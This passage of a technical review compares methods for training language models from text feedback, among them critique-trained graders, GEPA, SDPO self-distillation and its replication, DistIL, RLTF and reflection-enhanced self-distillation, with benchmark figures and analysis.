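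The score may add little when the expert also provides a critique. In another test, the proxy saw the expert's critique without the score and produced its own grading. The researchers removed gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to produce the rest without seeing the critique, a form of self-distillation. This worked as well as training on the same number of the expert's complete gradings, and recovered about 80% of the gap. A human expert might therefore be able to skip the scores, which people often find hard to assign consistently.

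The two proxies differ in more than their training data, though. The one trained on critiques writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, while the one trained on scores gives only a score. Reasoning might make a grader more robust even if it had never seen an expert's critique. A fairer test would let both proxies reason and train only one of them on critiques. Ye and Benton also made this comparison only for stories, and ran each method only once or twice.

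### Critiques written by people

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to that fairer test in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using human critiques. They train graders to compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. Training normally rewards the right pick, which a grader can make half the time by guessing. Even strong models often pick correctly for bad reasons. Judged against human critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases it got right.

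The method gives the grader an extra reward when it picks the right answer and its main arguments match a human critique. For the many pairs with no human critique, a second model predicts this extra reward. That model keeps learning during training because a fixed one became less accurate as the grader changed. With everything else the same, the extra reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but that isn't the average of the seven scores it lists.) The difference was larger when each grader was used to train a language model. AI judges preferred the answers of the model whose grader had learned from critiques in 52% of comparisons, and the other model's in 39%.

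That result looks fragile. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained this method and an ordinary right-or-wrong grader on the same 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The method scored 66.3% to the ordinary grader's 65.9% on one base model, and 67.2% to 67.4% on the other. Their own method, which scored 69.2% and 70.3%, turns each critique into a checklist of points a good critique should cover. When every attempt at a pair fails, it shows the grader which points the attempts missed or got wrong.

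Human critiques can improve a grader that already reasons, but apparently not by much if training reduces each critique to a single similarity score. Part of EnGRICH's gain may also come from Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model that prepared the checklists.

It is harder to say how well Ye and Benton's loop would work with human experts. Claude Opus 4.1, which stood in for the experts, doesn't get tired or give perfunctory feedback, and its prompt specified its preferences, including a dislike of clichés. It also judged the final stories, so the results show that the stories came to match its preferences. Some evidence suggests that strong models can replace human graders. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three strong models agreed with medical and scientific graders about as well as such graders agree with one another. But the models were deciding whether an answer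 met a specific criterion, which depends less on taste than judging fiction does.

### Rewriting the prompt instead

An expert's critique could also go straight to the model that does the writing, with no proxy in between. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduce in *GEPA*, improves a model's prompt in this way and leaves its weights unchanged:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool. Any prompt that does best on at least one validation problem is eligible, unless another prompt is at least as good throughout.
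2. Run the model with it on a few problems, and keep the reasoning along with any text from the evaluation, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Show this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on those problems, score it on the validation set and add it to the pool.

On six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 54.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 45.2% for the original prompt. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 3,900, mostly to score prompts. GEPA's largest lead over GRPO was on questions that require combining several documents (62% against 43%), but GRPO did better on competition mathematics (38% against 32%). Agrawal and colleagues' headline figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from an instruction-following task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. That result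 isn't very impressive, because GRPO left the model slightly worse than before and GEPA improved it by less than 2 points.

GEPA also uses text feedback that GRPO doesn't. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that success after few attempts may come from this richer feedback, or from a task that happens to suit a short instruction, so the comparison can't show that changing prompts is better than changing weights.

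When Ye and Benton gave a prompt optimizer of this kind a budget of hundreds to thousands of expert samples, it recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans. They conclude that the best performance requires changing the weights. The smaller budgets might explain some of the shortfall. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that with 250 calls to the model, GEPA returned the original prompt unchanged in 86% of runs. But rubrics recovered 35% of the gap for stories with about 3,000 samples, so a small budget can't easily explain why the optimizer recovered none of it.

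The kind of task probably matters more. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly by telling it to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in the expected form. The model had been losing marks because it lacked these instructions. A small model that writes dull stories may well have been told to write interesting ones already, so new instructions may help it less.

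Prompts and weights can also improve together. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include GEPA's lead author, states that prompt optimization alone typically can't match training the weights. Its method alternates the two. On three tasks, this reached the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps. It also levelled off higher, at an estimated 25% against 17% on the hardest task. GEPA uses the written feedback to improve the prompts, while the weights still learn from the scalar reward alone.

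## Training a model on its own reading of feedback: results and replication

A language model can often find the mistake in its own answer after reading an error message. Self-distillation uses this ability by making the model with the feedback the teacher and the same model without it the student. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

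### Rescoring each token

SDPO repeats four steps:

1. The student answers a question $x$. Its answer $y$ is a sequence of tokens.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message or a failed test. If another of the model's attempts at the same question succeeded, $f$ can include that solution.
3. The teacher reads the question and the feedback, then recalculates how probable each token of the original answer was. It doesn't write a new answer, so this step is fast.
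4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss adds up the disagreement between the two at every position $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that position, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum p \log(p/q)$ is zero when the probabilities $p$ and $q$ agree. Each update holds the teacher fixed, because otherwise training could shrink the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

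GRPO gives attempt $i$ one score, its reward minus the group's average, and applies that score to every token. SDPO gives each possible next token $\hat y$ its own:

$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad A^{\text{SDPO}}_{i,t}(\hat y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, f_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher objects only to the part of the code that sets the end of the range. With invented probabilities, the scores for what comes after the "n" might look like this:

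| Continuation | Without feedback | With feedback | SDPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "+ 1" | 90% | 10% | −2.20 |
| closing bracket | 8% | 85% | +2.36 |
| anything else | 2% | 5% | +0.92 |

The scores are close to zero everywhere else. GRPO would instead give the same score to every token of this failed answer, even the correct ones.

The teacher changes during training because it shares the student's weights, and this can make training unstable. When Hübotter and colleagues used the latest student as the teacher, accuracy on coding problems peaked at 36.1%. It reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its starting weights, and 49.3% with one updated slowly toward the student.

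### The original results

The main test used the 131 programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6 and the small model Qwen3-8B, which began at 27.9% accuracy. SDPO raised this to 48.8% and GRPO to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

The feedback included successful attempts as well as error messages. After 60 training steps, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with a successful attempt alone and 48.3% with both. GRPO reached 41.2% after 80 steps, so error messages alone showed no clear advantage over a pass-or-fail reward, but they helped much more when combined with a successful attempt.

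The second set of tests covered science questions and tool use, where the model has to call the right software function. These tasks returned no text, so successful attempts at the same question served as feedback. Hübotter and colleagues report an average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO over five subjects and two models, though the individual results they list average 70.0% and 66.8%. About 70% of the gap comes from one case, chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO did better in biology with both models.

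SDPO's answers in these tests were also about a third as long as GRPO's. Its advantage in coding grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on the weakest model tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B. This makes sense because SDPO relies on the model's ability to interpret its feedback.

### New problems

The coding test had a serious flaw because the model trained on the same 131 problems later used to measure its accuracy. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the final score used all of them. A program that passes half of a problem's test cases will usually pass the rest, since they all check the same specification.

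In October, *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment, using half the problems for training and the other half for testing. It trained each of three models four times, for 200 steps each time. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new test cases | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
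|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's large gains did not carry over to a single unseen set. Qwen3-14B's change was too small to distinguish from zero, but Olmo clearly got worse. Qwen3-14B also produced fewer distinct solutions to each practised problem after SDPO than after GRPO, which suggests it was memorizing particular programs.

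Most of GRPO's improvement on Qwen3-8B didn't transfer to new problems either. It gained about 20 points on practised problems but only 3.7 on new ones, which is two or three of the roughly 65 problems in each half. The original comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, was misleading for both methods because their models had just practised on the test.

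The replication confirms that SDPO learns quickly at first. After 80 steps, roughly where the original comparison stopped, it led GRPO on practised problems with all three models. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO scored 44.1% and GRPO 41.2% on new test cases for these problems. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps on both Qwen models, but not on Olmo. On unseen problems, SDPO was already behind after 80 steps. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 30.1% and GRPO 33.3%.

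### Other subjects

The original science and tool-use tests did use separate questions for training and testing, and SDPO's gains there hold up better. In the replication with Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on new questions in the subject being trained rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO usually improved faster early in training. After 200 steps, it was ahead of GRPO in chemistry (77.7% against 68.9%) and behind in tool use (53.5% against 66.3%), and the two scored similarly in the other subjects.

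Adhinarta and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other four subjects. The table gives the average change in accuracy on those.

| Trained on | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Some of the losses are severe. After SDPO training in biology, accuracy in materials science fell from 59.0% to 32.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. After training in physics, average accuracy in tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, although the size of the drop varied a lot between runs.

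Hübotter and colleagues had found much less forgetting. After their coding run, average accuracy on tests of general knowledge, writing and following instructions fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO, and to 41.8% with GRPO. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Their SDPO settings for science use a learning rate ten times that of their coding settings, and ten times the default for GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues followed the original settings, so SDPO may have damaged other abilities partly because it changed the weights faster. A comparison at equal learning rates would help to settle this.

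Larger studies also find that such settings matter. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) trained two models 1,200 times on five tasks, including base-nine arithmetic, with a teacher that saw a reference answer. The student learned more as the teacher followed it more closely, up to a point that depended on the task and the model, and learned less beyond that point. This may be why a moving teacher helped in some earlier studies and hurt in others. Ordinary training on the reference answers produced the most learning on most tasks, but most versions of self-distillation preserved more of the model's general ability for the same amount learned.

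### One hard problem at a time

Overfitting to a problem doesn't matter if solving that problem is the whole aim. Hübotter and colleagues tested this case on nine very hard programming problems, which Qwen3-8B would solve less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts. SDPO updated the weights after every 16 attempts until one succeeded, whereas GRPO can't learn anything until the first success.

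Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the model's context. The teacher could rarely solve the problems itself at the start. Its initial accuracy was zero on 15 of the 19 problems in a wider hard set, but its token scores helped the student make progress.

If each failed attempt loses one point, regret up to the first success equals the number of failures, so this experiment measures something close to regret. The headline threefold saving is in the number of attempts needed to solve 22% of cases. The average saving was 20%, with SDPO using 1,739 attempts and repeated sampling using 2,180, counting unsolved runs as 2,750. SDPO was slower than repeated sampling on four of the nine problems. The test also left out problems that none of the methods solved, so it gives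 little evidence of how often SDPO would succeed on an arbitrary hard problem.

### Which way the updates point

Why would a teacher with more information fail to improve the student on new problems? Adhinarta and colleagues looked for the answer in the direction of the updates. For a small step of size $\eta$ in direction $g$, the average reward on unseen problems changes by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla J, g\rangle,$$

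where $\nabla J$ is the direction that raises that reward fastest. The step helps if the two directions have a positive cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The researchers estimated $\nabla J$ by applying GRPO to the unseen problems, and compared it with the update that each method made from the training problems.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
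|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | −0.167 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +0.013 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +0.422 | +0.062 |

SDPO's updates were nearly identical from run to run, while GRPO's were noisy. Low noise is one of the attractions of self-distillation, but on Qwen3-8B SDPO moved consistently in the wrong direction. Hübotter and colleagues had acknowledged that their token scores are biased, meaning that training on them doesn't exactly optimize expected reward.

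The comparison may favour GRPO, which also supplied the reference direction, and the researchers measured the directions only at the start of training. The SDPO figure for Qwen3-14B has an error of ±0.112, so its sign is uncertain. Olmo's SDPO similarity was slightly positive, yet its accuracy on unseen problems later fell by almost ten points, so the initial direction doesn't fully explain the results.

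Adhinarta and colleagues prove that the directions would agree if the teacher were ideal, meaning that it multiplied the probability of every correct answer by the same factor and then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 100%. Suppose a student gives 10% to each of two correct programs, A and B, and 80% to wrong ones. An ideal teacher with a factor of 4 would give 25% to each correct program after rescaling. A teacher that has just read program B might give 5% to A and 75% to B. This teacher is right much more often than the student, but copying it makes the student less likely to write A. What the student learns about B may not help on a different problem.

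They also tested a related method for mathematics, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), whose teacher reads a reference solution. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% on three competitions before training and 65.0% afterwards. Removing the solution gave 65.3%, and replacing it with the solution to a different problem gave 65.1%, so the content of the solution apparently made no difference.

The larger gains from OPSD appeared when the trained model answered without its "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning. These gains depended on whether the teacher used thinking mode. Accuracy rose from 19.3% to 44.6% with a thinking teacher that saw no reference solution, but only to 19.5% with a non-thinking teacher that saw one. The trained model had mostly learned to reason at length in a mode meant for short answers. Error messages might contribute more than reference solutions did, but checking this would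 require a similar test with irrelevant messages.

### A better teacher that lowers reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* had already proved in June that a teacher can earn more reward than the student on average and still pull the student towards worse actions. The proof uses a bandit with three actions.

| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
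|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 |

The last column shows one idealized step with SDPO's loss, of size $\eta = 0.1$. The step changes the probability of action $a$ to

$$\pi'(a) = \pi(a)\Big[1 - \eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_T(a)} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_T)\Big)\Big],$$

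where $\pi$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The KL term is 0.768. The log ratio is −1.79 for the excellent action, 2.20 for the mediocre one and −0.26 for the bad one. The student uses the mediocre action nine times as often as the teacher, so the step cuts it sharply. That probability has to go somewhere. The formula multiplies each change by the student's current probability, which is only 5% for the excellent action and 50% for the bad one. About 80% of the freed probability therefore goes to the bad action.

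The loss of reward in this example is temporary if the teacher stays fixed. With many small steps, the student's average reward falls to about 0.23 before rising to the teacher's 0.325. It returns to its starting level only after the log ratios shrink by about four fifths. In practice, the teacher keeps changing and training may stop long before then, so the direction of the early updates still matters.

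As in the bandit, SDPO's teacher was better than the student on average. Before training, the teacher solved 42.5% of the coding problems when it wrote its own answers with both kinds of feedback in view, and the student solved 27.9%. This doesn't show that SDPO had the same failure as the bandit.

### DistIL

The alternative method, DistIL, is based on DAgger, an older way of learning by imitation in which an expert advises the learner on situations the learner has got itself into. DistIL minimizes

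$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[-\sum_t\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s_t)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the question together with the answer so far. This loss weights each token by the teacher's probability, while SDPO's weights it by the student's. An idealized step then moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher:

$$\pi' \approx \pi + \eta(\pi_T - \pi).$$

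With the same step size in the bandit, the excellent action rises to 7.5%, the mediocre one falls to 41% and the bad one rises to 51.5%. Average reward increases from 0.275 to 0.280, a tenth of the way to the teacher's. The researchers prove that a small enough step always helps if the teacher is better on average. They assume that the student can represent a move in the teacher's direction, and they ignore how the step changes the situations the student reaches. DistIL can also learn from samples of what the teacher would write next, so a human expert could be the teacher.

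DistIL also adds a term discouraging early tokens that lead to later disagreement between the student and the teacher. SDPO compares the two at each token without considering how an early choice affects later disagreement.

The example that motivates this term is less convincing than the bandit. It has two steps, and the teacher chooses at random among three options at the first. The student and teacher disagree only after option A. SDPO's updates leave the student choosing each first option 1/3 of the time, while the full calculation lowers A to 1/5 and raises B to 2/5. Avoiding disagreement helps only when the student and teacher disagree in places that lead to low reward. It helps here because the example rewards B. If the example rewarded A instead, the same change would lower the student's average reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

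The experimental evidence is also mixed. Hübotter and colleagues tried accounting for later disagreement in SDPO and found no measurable gain. DistIL did better with the extra term than without it in materials science, the only subject for which its developers report this comparison.

### Regret against the teacher

DistIL's regret theorem bounds the gap between the average reward of the teacher, $J(\pi_T)$, and that of the trained student, $J(\hat\pi)$. Up to a constant,

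$$J(\pi_T) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 HC}{2}}\Big(\frac{2C_0}{n}\Big)^{1/4} + \frac{\mu HC}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2C_0}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training rounds and $H$ is the length of an answer. $\sigma^2$ measures how much the teacher's reward varies with its own random choices. $\mu$ is the most that a single wrong token can reduce the reward if the teacher takes over afterwards. $C_0$ measures how far the student starts from the teacher, and $C$ is the largest ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's at any time in training.

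The theorem uses an unusual definition of regret. It compares the student with the teacher rather than with the best possible answer, so a student that perfectly copied a poor teacher would have no regret. It also counts only the reward of the policy that training returns, not the reward lost during training.

The theorem assumes a fixed teacher, but in the experiments the teacher is given different feedback for each attempt and usually changes as the student does. The theorem also assumes that $C$ and $C_0$ are finite. For a language model, $C$ can be very large because the teacher may assign high probability to a token that the student would almost never write. The practical version of DistIL also uses a different update rule and averages the term for later disagreement over the length of the answer.

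The bound is loose even in the three-action bandit, where $H = 1$, $C = 6$ and $C_0 = 0.60$, and the teacher's rewards give $\sigma^2 = 0.21$ and $\mu = 0.675$. Leaving out the constant, the bound is about 0.22 after 1,000 rounds, although the student started only 0.05 behind the teacher. The bound falls below 0.05 only after more than 100,000 rounds.

### Do DistIL's tests meet the objection?

DistIL did better than SDPO in most of its developers' experiments. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

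| Test | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, four subjects | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Coding | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| Mathematics, five tests | 66.4% | 67.3% | 68.0% |

The coding result doesn't address the objection raised in the replication. It follows the SDPO set-up, which uses the same problems for training and evaluation but different test cases. A 1.5-point lead over SDPO on these problems doesn't show that DistIL would avoid SDPO's losses on unseen ones.

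The science result comes from new questions, but only in the subject the model trained on. Nobody tested whether DistIL lowers accuracy in other subjects, where the replication found SDPO's largest drops. The GRPO figures are identical to those Hübotter and colleagues published, so they seem to come from that earlier experiment rather than a new run alongside DistIL.

Mathematics is the best test of the three, because the training and test problems came from different sources. The models trained on 738 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all of 512 attempts, and the feedback was a correct solution. GRPO left the models unchanged, since every attempt at these problems failed. DistIL raised Qwen3-8B's average by 1.6 points and Qwen3-4B's by 2.7. On the AIME 2025 competition, Qwen3-4B improved from 50.3% to 55.3% with DistIL but scored 49.6% with SDPO.

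These results show some transfer to new problems, but they have two weaknesses. The researchers report the best version of each model from the first 100 steps, which can inflate small gains. This choice could not raise GRPO's scores because its models never changed. The researchers also didn't try removing the solutions or swapping them between problems. When Adhinarta and colleagues did this with OPSD, the gains on the competitions remained.

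DistIL's different loss may account for only a small part of its lead. Zuin and colleagues compared losses weighted by the teacher's probabilities with losses weighted by the student's, and found that this choice mattered less than how closely the teacher followed the student. The student learned slightly more when the loss was weighted by the teacher's probabilities, but this reduced general ability in one of the two models.

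## Training on revised answers, and which critiques help

SDPO rescores the tokens of a failed answer with the feedback in context. A trainer could instead have the model revise its answer after reading a critique, then train it on the revision. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, in a setting they call Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF). The model receives critiques during training, but users see only its first answer, which it writes without one.

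### Why the second answer improves and the first doesn't

Each training example has two turns:

1. The model answers a question $x_0$ with $y_0$ and gets a reward $r_0$.
2. A critic, here a much larger language model, writes a critique.
3. The model reads the question, its own answer and the critique, which together form a new prompt $x_1$. It writes a revised answer $y_1$ and gets a reward $r_1$.

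Ordinary multi-turn training maximizes the sum of the two rewards. This makes a good revision more probable when the critique is in context, but not directly when the model sees only the question. The first answer is also updated, but only using its own reward and the revision's reward. Song and colleagues point out that this objective would still make sense if meaningless tokens replaced every critique.

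In Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, multi-turn GRPO raised the accuracy of second answers from 11.9% to 63.6%. First answers reached 35.2%, slightly below the 37.3% from ordinary GRPO, which never used a critique. On a shortest-path puzzle, second answers reached 83.6%, while first answers reached 38.4%, about the same as the 38.5% from ordinary GRPO.

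The one large exception is Binary Matrix, where the model has to find each cell's distance to the nearest zero. Multi-turn GRPO brought first-answer accuracy to 95.0%, while ordinary GRPO brought it only to 12.5%. The same weights produce first and revised answers, so skill gained in revising can carry over to first attempts, but apparently not reliably.

### Training the first answer towards the revision

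The first RLTF method, self-distillation, adds an update that carries the revision back to the original question:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_1^i - b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1^i\mid x_0).$$

The model wrote $y_1$ after seeing the critique, but this update changes the probability of $y_1$ given the question alone. The prompt requires each revision to be a fresh solution that never mentions the critique, because the model might otherwise learn to refer to critiques that its users never gave.

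GRPO would normally set the baseline $b$ to the average reward of the revisions, but this fails when critiques work well. If each of eight revisions is 95% likely to succeed, all eight succeed with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. Every reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from eight correct solutions, even if all of its first attempts were wrong. In general, a group of $N$ revisions that each succeed with probability $p$ gives no signal with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$.

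Song and colleagues therefore set $b$ to the average reward of the first attempts. If one of eight first attempts was right, $b$ is 0.125 and each correct revision counts as +0.875. This signal shrinks only as the first attempts become reliable. There is still no signal if all the first attempts and revisions fail.

They prove that this baseline doesn't bias the update, because the first attempts are already fixed when the model writes its revisions. The proof needs importance weights, which multiply each revision's update by $\pi(y_1\mid x_0)/\pi(y_1\mid x_1)$ to correct for the critique's influence on the revision. These weights turned out to be unusable, since on questions from the AIME mathematics competition the logarithm of the probability ratio over a whole answer averaged 142, a factor of about $10^{62}$. The final method leaves the weights out and accepts some bias.

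The choice of baseline then affects the average update as well as its noise. Write $s$ for $\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)$, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the success rates of first attempts and revisions. Without the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-b)\,s\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-p_1)\,s\big] + (p_1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}[s].$$

The first term is roughly what a baseline of revisions would give. The second makes the model imitate all of its revisions, right or wrong, and grows with how much the critiques helped. This may be partly why the method works, though the proof doesn't cover it.

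In tests on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, the first-attempt baseline clearly beat the usual one. Versions with clipped importance weights were unstable. Imitating the correct revisions also did worse, since that method learns nothing from failed revisions.

### Predicting the critique

The second RLTF method, feedback modelling, asks the model to critique its own answer and trains it to produce the critic's actual words. The method adds this prediction task to multi-turn GRPO training.

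Critiques are useful here because every attempt gets one, even when few attempts succeed. Song and colleagues show that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. The untrained model solved 0.1% of the Binary Matrix puzzles, so this would take about a thousand attempts. They also prove, for a simplified model early in training, that learning to predict critiques changes the model's internal representation in directions that rewards hardly affect. The proof requires critiques varied enough to carry information about those directions, and it doesn't establish that the reward will rise.

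A model trained this way can also critique and revise its own answers without a separate critic. This further improved results on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Results on new problems

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and the critic was Qwen3-235B. The table gives scores for first answers, written without critiques. The writing scores are marks out of 10 from AI judges.

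| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | RLTF self-distillation | RLTF feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
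| LitBench stories | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

All of these tests use different problems from those in training. For each puzzle, the researchers generated 20,000 examples and kept 200 for testing. Unless they removed duplicates, some Binary Matrix test grids probably also appeared in training, because the grids are 3 to 5 cells wide and only 512 different 3-by-3 grids exist. The mathematics tests are stricter because the training problems came from other collections. The lead over ordinary GRPO on those tests was only 2 to 8 points. WritingBench includes business and legal writing, while the models had trained only on stories.

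RLTF also did better on AIME 2024, but the test has just 30 problems. Its largest lead over GRPO, 8.8% against 5.8%, is less than one problem.

GRPO scored low on Shortest Path because the model fell into answering "infeasible" for every grid, which is correct only when no path exists. A critique could correct this by pointing to a legal move the model had missed, but the critique in the published example also listed every square on the route to the goal. The critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so part of the gain may come from passing a larger model's solutions to a smaller one. Training directly on the critic's own solutions would have tested this, but that comparison is missing.

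Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques matters. They kept the self-distillation method and replaced each critique with a single sentence on whether the previous answer was correct. First and second answers were clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. This is better evidence that language helps than the comparison with GRPO, because only the feedback changed.

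They also tried Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt without changing the model's weights. It barely changed the puzzle scores but reached 8.25 on LitBench, well above GRPO's score. As with GEPA, the benefit of rewriting prompts depended on the task.

### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, June 2026) compares two kinds of feedback that both contain the right answer. Kara and Ersoy trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard mathematics problems with a form of self-distillation close to SDPO. Depending on the condition, the teacher read either a reference solution or a critique by a larger model, QwQ-32B, which had seen the reference solution. They trained a third model with GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards.

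The critic had to copy the student's correct steps, replace the first wrong step with a right one, and continue from there to the answer in the student's notation. The table shows results on 30 unseen problems, with 12 attempts at each.

| Training | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
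| Step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

On average accuracy, the aligned critique beat GRPO by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27.

Kara and Ersoy examined the token scores to find the reason. When the teacher was given a reference solution, it assigned lower probabilities to nearly every token, even when the student's answer was entirely correct, because the reference used different wording and a different method. This in effect pushed the student to change its style along with its mistakes. When the teacher was given an aligned critique, the scores were positive on correct steps and sharply negative just after an error.

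Small changes in the critique's wording could spoil this pattern. If the critic wrote "This step is correct" without copying the step, the scores on correct work turned negative again. If it copied the wrong step and then corrected it, the scores on the error became positive, apparently because language models tend to continue text already in their context. The critique that worked copied the student's solution only up to the mistake. These comparisons rest on plots of example answers, and the researchers don't report accuracy for the failed wordings.

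The accuracy figures warrant some caution too. They come from 12 attempts at each of 30 problems, or 360 in total, so the 5.27-point lead over reference solutions amounts to 19 more correct attempts. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint separately for each measure, using the same 30 problems.

Another problem with the 16-point lead over GRPO is that much of it could come from pairing a teacher in thinking mode with a student not in thinking mode, as both self-distillation runs did. In Adhinarta and colleagues' tests, that pairing raised accuracy a great deal even when the teacher saw no solution. The pairing can't explain the gap between critiques and reference solutions, since both conditions used it.

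### Making sense of an error message

A program's error message is about the model's own attempt, but it often doesn't show how to fix it. In May 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* that this seriously limited SDPO. When SDPO made eight attempts at each question, its teacher usually had a successful one to draw on. With one attempt per question, the teacher had only the raw feedback, and accuracy on a financial labelling task was well below the eight-attempt version's. Training with one attempt barely helped, raising accuracy from 39.3% to 40.9%.

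Their method, RESD, adds a step in which the model interprets its failures:

1. The model makes one attempt and receives the feedback.
2. If the attempt failed, the model writes a reflection on what probably went wrong and how to avoid it.
3. It adds any general lesson to a "playbook" that persists through training. It also marks existing entries as helpful or harmful, and the system deletes those that do more harm than good.
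4. The teacher reads the reflection, the playbook and any saved solution to the same problem, then rescores the student's tokens.

In one example, the model had to use a small language made for the puzzle to write a program that accepts any tape containing the sequence BRBR. Its first program referred to a state that didn't exist. Its second passed 84% of the test cases but rejected the tape GBRBR because it began with a G. From that failure, the model worked out that its opening state should skip a G and keep searching. This fix introduced an endless loop on empty tapes, which the model corrected on its fourth try.

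The table shows the share of new problems that the models solved completely, averaged over four attempts. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B for the harder of the two simulation tasks and Qwen3-4B for the rest.

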